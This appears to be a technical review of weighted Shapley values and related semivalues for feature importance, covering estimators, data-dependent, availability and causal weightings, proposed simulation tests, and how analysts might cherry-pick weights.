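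*FW-Shapley* derives a kernel for the Beta weights by assuming that neighbouring context sizes have nearly equal total weight when there are many features. This isn't true at the extremes. Under Beta(16,1), the largest context has a sixteenth of the total weight of the next size down, however many features there are. The sum p_(s−1) + p_s does not require this approximation. *FW-Shapley* presents its regression form as the first for these weights, whereas Witter and colleagues trace general regression forms to the 1998 work.

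Other changes to the weights in KernelSHAP do not affect what the scores mean. With many features, the method evaluates only a random sample of submodels, drawn with probabilities proportional to the kernel, and weights each by how often it was drawn. Because these counts vary by chance, Olsen and Jullum replace them with fixed weights. They report that their best method needs 5 to 50 per cent fewer submodels than the version in the SHAP software library to reach the same accuracy. If the program evaluated every submodel, their method would return the usual Shapley values, whereas a different kernel would generally give different values.

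### Changing the loss

Li and colleagues also keep the regression's weights equal but change how it penalises errors. They sum the errors' sizes, each raised to a power p. With p = 2 this gives the Banzhaf value. Larger powers put more emphasis on the worst errors, and in the limit p = ∞ the regression minimises the largest error.

Every p above 1 gives the same scores in the three-feature example. A and B overlap by 3.24, and the regression spreads this overlap evenly over the four combinations of A and B. Each error is 0.81, and the scores are 2.38, 1.62 and 1.

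The choice matters when a few submodels are exceptional. If A has nine exact copies, every submodel explains 4 except the empty one, which explains nothing. That one exception barely affects the Banzhaf value, which is about 0.008 for each copy. It has much more effect on the fit with p = ∞, where each copy scores 0.4, the same as its Shapley value. Li and colleagues also allow weights based on q in these regressions, but the weights have less influence when p is large. At q = 0.8, A scores 1.41 with p = 2 and 2.10 with p = 5.

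Li and colleagues prove that, for every p above 1, the scores keep the semivalues' symmetry, are never negative for a feature that never lowers the value, and give a feature with a constant gain exactly that gain. Adding a constant-gain feature doesn't change the other scores. The scores generally don't satisfy efficiency, and with more than two features they satisfy linearity only when p = 2. With p = 1, the best fit may not be unique, and adding a constant-gain feature can change the other scores.

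Li and colleagues used the inclusion AUC to test how well these scores rank features for single predictions of small boosted-tree models on 12 datasets. The scores with p = 5 did better than the best of 11 size weightings on eight datasets. The improvement was usually a few per cent or less, but larger on some datasets. On the letter-recognition data, for example, the AUC was 1.85 for the best size weighting, 2.48 for p = 5 and 2.59 for p = 10. These results concern only ranking. In the three-feature example, the scores rank B above C for every p and get an AUC of 13, one less than the best order.

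The least core, an older idea from game theory, uses a one-sided penalty. It requires the scores to add up to the value of the full model and minimizes the largest shortfall, which is the amount by which a group's total score falls below what the group could explain alone. In the example, A alone explains 4, and B and C together explain 4.24, so scores that add up to 5 must fall short for at least one of them. The largest shortfall can't be smaller than 1.62, and only the scores 2.38, 1.62 and 1 achieve this, which are again the Shapley values.

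In other cases, the least core contains many solutions. If Y = A × B × C with independent features, giving A the whole value of 1 gives every group at least its own value, and so does giving each feature 1/3. The egalitarian least core chooses the solution with the smallest sum of squares, here 1/3 each. Li and colleagues prove that it satisfies efficiency and the same properties as the scores with p above 1, but not linearity. In their tests, it beat the best size weighting on five of the 12 datasets.

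The least core also prevents feature j's score from exceeding its LOCO score by more than the largest shortfall. This is because the other features' scores must add up to at least what those features explain without j, minus that shortfall, and all the scores together add up to the full model's value. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) uses this limit to study image regions that support a prediction when little else is visible but weaken it when the rest of the image is there. Shapley values can give such regions a lot of credit because they average over both situations.

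In one of their photographs of a stove, adding the fire to most of the image lowered the model's score for "stove" from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley value was 3.60, while its least-core score was 0.85. Nagarajan and colleagues found a similar difference in a controlled test on 100 pictures of cats, where a red marker that the model associated with dogs usually got a higher Shapley value than least-core score. However, they imposed the least-core conditions on only 6,400 random groups of image patches, plus the empty and the full image. Their theoretical limit depends on the condition for the whole picture without the marker, which such a random sample almost certainly omits. The test therefore supports the general pattern but doesn't confirm the theorem.

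### Sampling contexts and reusing submodels

With 30 features there are more than a billion submodels, so one usually has to estimate the scores from a sample. If the weights are known in advance, the simplest method draws contexts with probabilities equal to the weights and averages the feature's gains. Under the Shapley weights, A gains 4 in half of the draws and 0.76 in the other half, so its gains have a standard deviation of 1.62. The average over 400 contexts has a standard error of about 0.08. Adding a hundred independent features with separate effects leaves this standard error the same, because they don't change A's gains.

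However, each context requires two submodels and provides a gain for only one feature. Witter and colleagues describe a way to use every submodel for every feature, which Wang and Jia first applied to Banzhaf values. The score of feature j is a sum over submodels in which, as before, v(S) has the coefficient p_(s−1) if S contains j and −p_s if it doesn't. To estimate this sum, one draws submodels from any convenient distribution, multiplies each value by its coefficient, divides by the probability of drawing that submodel, and averages the results. The average is unbiased as long as every submodel with a nonzero coefficient can be drawn.

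An analyst can therefore fit the submodels for a single sample of contexts and compute scores for many weightings, such as Shapley, Banzhaf and Beta, by changing only the coefficients. However, the variance is higher when the sampling distribution differs from the target weights. The table shows how many times more contexts reweighting requires than direct sampling from the target weights, assuming the gains are about equally large at every size.

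| Sampled from | Reweighted to | Ten features | Thirty features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley weights | Banzhaf | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Banzhaf weights | Shapley | 12 | 1.2 million |

The rows differ so much because Banzhaf sampling almost never draws the empty or the full context. With 30 features, these two contexts together have a fifteenth of the Shapley weight. It is therefore better to compare several weightings using samples from a distribution that covers all context sizes, such as the Shapley weights.

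### Correcting a simpler model

A second drawback of reusing submodels is that the variance depends on the size of the values v(S), which are usually much larger than the gains. With equal weights in the three-feature example, a single draw for A has a standard deviation of 7.1, compared with 1.62 for a sampled gain.

Witter and colleagues reduce this variance with a regression adjustment. They fit a simpler function f to the sampled values and choose a type of function whose scores are easy to compute exactly, such as a linear function or a set of decision trees. Because the scores are linear in the value function,

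score(v) = score(f) + score(v − f)

and only the last term needs sampling. If f fits well, the remaining errors are small and so is the variance. In the example, subtracting the best linear fit brings the standard deviation for A down from 7.1 to 1.62, and each submodel still serves all three features.

With 40 submodel evaluations per feature on eight datasets, the version with trees had an average squared error for Shapley values 11 times lower than averaging over random orders, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP and 3.4 times lower than the best earlier method. Across 12 size weightings, its error was 390 times lower than the best earlier method's. The explained model in the second comparison was a random forest, which probably favours a tree-based f. But a linear f also reduced the error about 70-fold, so a large part of the improvement doesn't depend on f and the model both using trees.

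Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that many existing estimators, including those that never fit an explicit f, have the same main source of error. This error depends on the sampling distribution and on how well the explicit or implied f matches the submodels' values. Their method, EASE, uses a fifth of the submodel evaluations for a pilot sample, finds the submodel sizes where f leaves the largest weighted errors, and samples those sizes more often. On six real Shapley-value benchmarks, EASE had the lowest error over most of the range tested for the number of submodel evaluations. Its advantage over the regression adjustment was small where a linear f already fitted well. For weighted Banzhaf values in simulated games, some specialised estimators did better than EASE.

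EASE learns from data where to sample, but dividing by the sampling probabilities cancels the effect of the learned distribution. The target remains the same, so EASE's weights aren't data-dependent in the sense of WeightedSHAP.

Another option is to train a network to predict the scores directly. Once trained, the network in *FW-Shapley* explained 1,000 images in 1.42 seconds. Its inclusion AUC was on average 27 per cent better than that of FastSHAP, a similar network for ordinary Shapley values. In data valuation, it took 1.3 minutes, compared with 456 minutes for a fast existing method. It was still about 14 times faster when half an hour of training is included. None of these tests compares the network's output with exact Beta scores, so they don't show how accurately it computes the weighting it was designed for.

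### When the weights come from the data

These estimators assume that the weights are known and that evaluating submodel S gives v(S) exactly. Both assumptions fail for Verdinelli and Wasserman's weights, which divide accuracy by dependence. Each v(S) comes from a model refitted to limited data, and sampling more contexts doesn't remove the errors in those fits.

The weights also make submodels harder to reuse. A context's weight for feature j depends on the accuracy of the submodel that adds j to it, so the weight is unknown until that larger submodel has been fitted too. Measuring the dependence between j and the context also requires a regression of j on the context. With 30 features and 500 sampled contexts for each, the total is up to 45,000 regressions. The regression adjustment no longer works either, because changing the value function from v to v − f would also change the weights.

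Using the same data for the weights and the gains creates a bias, as with the cutoff for strong submodels, and adding more contexts can't remove it. Suppose feature j adds nothing to any context, and every submodel with j has a true loss of 0.1 compared with the full model. The estimated value of each such submodel is 0.05 too high or too low, with equal probability. If it is too high, the estimated gain is 0.05 and the estimated loss is 0.05. If it is too low, the estimated gain is −0.05 and the estimated loss is 0.15. Weighting by one over the estimated loss gives contexts with overestimates three times the weight of those with underestimates, so the weighted average gain over many contexts approaches 0.025 instead of 0.

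Sample splitting removes this link by estimating the weights from one half of the observations and the gains from the other. It then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. In the example, luck in one half is independent of luck in the other, so the expected score is 0. Each half needs its own fits, which doubles the number of regressions and leaves each with half the data. If the submodels were fitted only once, with separate test data for the weights and the gains, a submodel that happened to fit well would do better on both test sets, and the weights and gains would still be related.

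The regression adjustment has a similar problem. If f is fitted to the same submodels used to correct it, the errors look too small and the correction is too weak. Witter and colleagues therefore divide the submodels into ten parts and correct each part with a function fitted to the other nine. When they skipped this step, the error with trees was typically 1.8 times as large, though the program ran 2.6 to 9.9 times faster. Because the step splits the submodels rather than the observations, it wouldn't remove the bias from data-dependent weights.

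The weights can still be inaccurate after the observations are split. An estimated loss can be close to zero by chance, which gives one context nearly all the weight. It can even be negative, because a smaller model often predicts new data better than the full one. The formula therefore still needs a floor, and with a low floor the score can change greatly from one random split to the next. Repeating the split several times and comparing the results would reveal this instability, but would require refitting every submodel each time.

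## Weightings still to be studied, and how to test one

Verdinelli and Wasserman arrived at their accuracy-over-dependence rule by starting from the score they wanted, decorrelated LOCO, and working back to the weights. The same steps can produce other weightings:

1. Name the quantity that the score should equal.
2. Find the contexts in which a feature's marginal contribution equals that quantity.
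3. Weight each context by how close it comes to the condition.
4. State which axioms the result violates.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues also start by defining the population quantity, then choose an estimation method, and turn to statistical guarantees last. Il Idrissi and colleagues begin with a quantity of interest too, but their method then requires a value function and an efficient way of sharing it, so the scores must always add up to the total.

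The second step can show that no weighting will work. In the earlier model Y = A − B, where A and B have correlation 0.9, decorrelated LOCO is 1 for A. But adding A gains only 0.01 alone and 0.19 after B, so no weighted average of the two can reach 1. One then has to change the quantity being averaged, for example by rescaling each gain as normalized LOCO does. After B, the rescaled gain is 0.19/0.19 = 1.

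### Other measures of accuracy and dependence

Verdinelli and Wasserman leave the measures of accuracy and dependence open and try only one pair. A natural extension of their scheme is an exponential weight,

exp( −λ × loss − κ × dependence )

where the loss is a share of the explained variance, and λ and κ set how strongly each factor counts. This never divides by zero, and it doesn't depend on the outcome's units. With λ = 50 and κ = 5, and correlation as the measure of dependence, A scores 3.96 and B scores 0.14 in the three-feature example, close to the targets of 4 and 0.

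The success doesn't carry over to Y = A + B + noise, where each feature should score 1 but instead scores 3.20 at λ = 50, 1.48 at λ = 100 and 0.20 at λ = 200. The exponential form removes the floors but still has the problem they caused. Estimation error makes it worse, because at λ = 50 an error of two percentage points in the held-out loss changes a context's weight by a factor of 2.7.

Canonical correlation has a different weakness, since it detects only linear relationships. Suppose W is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and Z is 3W² plus noise of variance 1. Their correlation is 0, although Z nearly determines the size of W. If the outcome is W² plus noise, W alone explains a variance of 2 but adds at most 0.11 once Z is known, so treating Z as an independent context would be a serious mistake. Distance correlation would avoid this mistake because it is zero only when variables are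 independent.

But if the outcome is 5W plus noise, W adds 25 both alone and after Z, because Z carries no information about the sign of W. Distance correlation would then penalise a context that gives the right gain. Independence is sufficient but not necessary for the right gain, so a better measure might count only the dependence that matters for predicting the outcome.

### Weights from the availability of features

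Naudot and colleagues describe weights as an assumption about which coalitions are more likely or more relevant. When a model has to run with whatever features are available, an analyst can look up how likely each coalition is. The target is then the average variance that feature j adds when it is available. The gain in context S applies when the other available features are exactly S, so its weight should be the probability of that, given that j is available. This weighting follows from their principle, though they don't propose it.

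The words "given that j is" matter when features go missing together. Suppose A and B are measured from the same blood sample, which the laboratory loses for 10 per cent of patients. When the sample arrives, each test still fails 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other. C is a bedside measurement available for 95 per cent of patients. A and B are each available for 81 per cent of patients, and an analyst who treats all failures as independent would use the first column of weights below.

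| Context of A | Gain of A | Weight if failures were independent | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 4 | 0.95% | 0.5% |
| B | 0.76 | 4.05% | 4.5% |
| C | 4 | 18.05% | 9.5% |
| B and C | 0.76 | 76.95% | 85.5% |
| **Score of A** | | **1.38** | **1.08** |

Whenever A is available, the sample must have arrived, so B is available 90 per cent of those times, not 81. The same correction lowers B's score from 0.62 to 0.32. C's score is 1 with or without the correction. Multiplying the correct scores by 0.81 gives the hospital's average loss per patient if it stopped measuring a feature, which is 0.88 for A and 0.26 for B.

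This interpretation holds only if dropping a feature doesn't change which other features are available. If doctors order B only when A is missing, dropping A would make them order B more often. Doctors also tend to order tests for patients they are worried about, so one would have to compute each submodel's value among the patients who have exactly the results it uses.

Availability weights satisfy linearity and the dummy axiom because they don't depend on the value function. They violate efficiency, and also symmetry if two otherwise interchangeable features have different patterns of availability.

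*Feature Selection by a Mechanism Design* (2021) also assigns a probability to each set of features, but it is the probability that the set is the relevant one, not that it will be available. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) deals with data sources that lack whole blocks of features. It still estimates the Shapley value for complete data, and examines whether the incomplete sources can make that estimate more precise.

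### Contexts that are valid adjustment sets

Someone deciding where to intervene may want the score to measure a feature's total causal effect. A valid adjustment set for feature j is a set of other variables that removes every non-causal association between j and the outcome without removing any of j's effect. In a linear model, when the context is a valid adjustment set, the gain from adding j equals the squared total effect times the variance in j that the context can't predict. Dividing the gain by that variance therefore gives the squared total effect in every valid context. One can then put all the weight on valid contexts and divide it among them in whatever way makes the estimate most precise.

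In the three-feature example, every context is valid for A and for C. The valid contexts for B depend on why A and B are correlated.

| Source of the correlation | Valid contexts for B | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B | those with A | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| B causes A | those without A | 4 | 3.24 | 1 |
| An unrecorded variable causes both | those with A | 4 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row B scores 0, compared with 1.62 under the causal entry orders described earlier. The scores in the second row add up to 8.24, far more than the full model explains, because B's effect passes through A and both features get credit for it. Efficiency therefore no longer holds, and neither does symmetry.

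The closest existing work keeps the Shapley weights. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) consider a glucose test for diabetes in which the reading rises with both the disease and the carbohydrates a patient ate at breakfast. Breakfast is independent of diabetes, but among patients with the same high reading, those who ate a lot are less likely to have diabetes, because breakfast accounts for the reading. The Shapley values therefore suggest that a big breakfast makes diabetes less likely. The paper's numbers imply that breakfast alone explains none of the outcome's variance, but that adding it to the best linear prediction from glucose explains a further 17 per cent of that variance. The Shapley weights would credit breakfast with half of this 17 per cent.

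Glucose is an effect of diabetes, so a context that contains it isn't a valid adjustment set. Only the empty context remains, and breakfast scores 0. Martin and Haufe reach the same result by changing the value function. They calculate how informative breakfast would be if someone had set the glucose level by intervention, which cuts the link between glucose and its causes.

No context can remove the direct influence of diabetes on the glucose reading, so glucose itself has no valid adjustment set and the weighting leaves its score undefined, whereas Martin and Haufe's method credits glucose as a sign of the disease. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) treats the choice between observing and intervening as separate from the choice of entry orders, so an analyst could combine a causal value function with causal weights. All of these methods need a causal graph, and an error in the graph can make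 an invalid context look valid.

### Less weight where data are sparse

For more on modified Shapley values, Verdinelli and Wasserman refer readers to *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022). That paper keeps the Shapley weights and changes the value function. Its method, cohort Shapley, defines the value of a feature set S as the average prediction for observations that resemble the observation being explained on every feature in S. It uses only observed combinations of feature values.

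In one of the paper's examples, a model of three yes-or-no features predicts 1 for one combination and 0 for the rest. If all combinations are equally common, the features of a person with prediction 0 get scores of −1/12, −1/12 and 1/24. If the combination with prediction 1 is impossible, all three scores are 0.

The group of similar observations shrinks as S grows, and Mase and colleagues point out that such averages become harder to estimate. One could respond by giving small groups less weight, for instance by multiplying each Shapley weight by n/(n + 100), where n is the number of observations left after adding the feature. Mase and colleagues don't suggest this, and it has an awkward consequence. With ten independent yes-or-no features, each split evenly, the weights depend on the size of the dataset:

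| Observations | Weight on the empty context | Weight on the largest context |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 1.5% |
| unlimited | 10% | 10% |

A feature like B, which gets its credit from small contexts, would lose importance merely because someone collected more data. *Sparsity Oriented Importance Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2016) describes such dependence on the data as an advantage, since every model is only an approximation. Reyero Lobo and colleagues want uncertainty about the model to affect the estimate of importance and its guarantees, but not the definition. Their view seems safer here, because otherwise two hospitals with identical patients but different numbers of records would be estimating different quantities. Lower weights might still reduce the total error in a small sample, but then one should judge them as an estimator of a fixed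 target.

### Entry orders chosen to fit a target

An analyst who needs the scores to add up can instead choose the distribution over entry orders, as Il Idrissi and colleagues suggest in general terms. The Shapley value uses the uniform distribution, which has the highest entropy, meaning it favours no order over another. Adding constraints or changing the objective would produce new distributions. The researchers also suggest choosing how features share dividends by using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass as efficiently as possible, and describe that approach as unexplored.

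Suppose an engineer is confident that B deserves a score of at most 0.5. The distribution closest to uniform within this limit gives 28.2 per cent to each of the three orders with A before B, and 5.1 per cent to each of the other three. A then scores 3.5, B scores 0.5 and C scores 1. If the constraint limits how much the orders violate priority on average, the solution has the exponential form that Lee, Tang and colleagues use for their soft priorities.

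Some targets still can't be reached because of efficiency, as in the model Y = A + B + noise. Fitting orders to a target is also of little use when the target is already known for every feature. The method is more useful when the analyst knows something about a few features, such as that a sensor can't affect the outcome, and wants to divide the remaining credit among the others without favoring any of them. Because fitting makes the order probabilities depend on the gains, the scores generally violate linearity.

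### A test with known answers

Verdinelli and Wasserman ran four simulations of LOCO, normalized LOCO, the Shapley value and decorrelated LOCO, each with 1,000 observations and 100 repetitions at several correlations. They didn't include their modified Shapley value, so these simulations are a good starting point for testing it.

Such a test should start with exact submodel values, before simulating any data. This separates errors caused by the weights from errors caused by the fitted models, and it takes almost no computing time. The exact scores below are for Y = A + B + noise, where the target for each feature is 1 whatever the correlation between A and B. "Ratio" is Verdinelli and Wasserman's formula with both floors at 0.1, and "exponential" uses λ = 50 and κ = 5.

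| Correlation | LOCO | Shapley | Ratio | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.37 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.90 | 2.84 | 3.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.95 | 3.22 | 3.69 |

Both modified weightings do worse than the Shapley value at high correlations, where the correction matters most. Normalized LOCO is 1 in every row. More data won't fix a candidate that fails at this stage.

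The models should include cases that are hard for different reasons. The three-feature example has a substitute with no effect, and Y = A + B has two correlated features that both matter. A third case is an interaction such as Y = A × B. As the correlation between A and B rises from 0 to 0.9 in this model, LOCO for A falls from 1 to 0.19, while the Shapley value for A rises from 0.5 to about 0.9. Decorrelated LOCO stays at 1. Verdinelli and Wasserman also saw LOCO and Shapley values move in opposite directions in two of their simulations.

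A fourth model should test the ranking. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (2020) proves that a redundant feature can have a higher Shapley value than all the features in the Markov boundary combined. The Markov boundary is the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant. Suppose Y = A × B + noise, where A and B are independent with mean 0, and a third feature is a nearly exact copy of A × B. The copy gets about two-thirds of the explained variance, because it gets nearly everything unless A and B both enter before it. A and B get about a sixth each, although they make the copy redundant.

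Candidates that pass would then be tested on simulated data. A reasonable design has ten features, correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, sample sizes of 200, 1,000 and 5,000, and 500 datasets for each combination. The comparison should include LOCO, normalized LOCO, the Shapley value and an estimate of decorrelated LOCO. The true target is computed from the known regression function by averaging over independently drawn features. Availability weights have a different target, so to test them one would withhold features at the assumed rates and measure the loss in accuracy.

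Each method needs to be tested with at least two kinds of fitted model. Verdinelli and Wasserman found that standard random forests underestimated normalized LOCO even when the outcome was linear, and that the error grew with the correlation between features. Fitting a linear regression first, then a forest to its residuals, largely fixed this. A tester who used only standard forests could blame the weights for an error caused by the forest.

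The results to report are:

- **Bias:** the average score minus the target, for each feature.
- **Variance:** how much the score varies between datasets.
- **Ranking errors:** how often a feature without effect outranks one that matters, and how often any two features with different targets are in the wrong order.
- **Sensitivity:** how far the scores move when each tuning constant is ten times larger or smaller.

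The tester should choose the constants on one group of models and keep them for the others. The tester could also run a placebo by shuffling a candidate's weights at random among the contexts, which keeps the same mixture of large and small weights but removes any connection to accuracy or dependence. If the shuffled version does as well, the formula isn't responsible for the improvement.

Mase and colleagues doubt that a "bakeoff" against known true attributions could settle which definition of importance is most appropriate. Such a simulation shows only whether a weighting achieves what its designer intended.

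### The analyst who picks the answer

The main objection to this freedom is that analysts could choose the weights that give the explanation they like. In the three-feature example, size-only weights allow three different rankings, and weights that differ between features allow all six. A company that wants a sensitive feature to look harmless would have many weightings to choose from.

An analyst can also manipulate feature importance while keeping the Shapley weights. *X Hacking* (2024) describes how someone could search through combinations of model types, data transformations and ways of filling in missing values until the SHAP values support a predetermined conclusion. Each choice is defensible on its own, but the resulting model must still predict well enough to avoid suspicion. Changing the weights doesn't affect the model or its accuracy, so an analyst who manipulates the weights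 doesn't face this constraint.

The Shapley weights are also a choice, but this only partly answers the objection, because a convention that everyone uses is hard to adjust to one dataset, even if it is arbitrary.

Fixing the weights beforehand is a stronger reply. The analyst would record the target, the weighting formula and its constants before computing any scores. For data-dependent weights, this means fixing the rule that produces them. The record must also cover the list of features, the method for fitting submodels and the value function, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. Otherwise the analyst could still change the scores through those choices. Publishing the Shapley value alongside the chosen score would let readers see what the new weights changed.

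The objection also applies to some weightings more than others. An auditor can check availability weights against the hospital's records of missing results, and outside experts can dispute an arrow in a causal graph. But no fact about patients determines whether λ should be 50 or 100, and in the model Y = A + B + noise, that choice alone changes A's score from 3.20 to 1.48.
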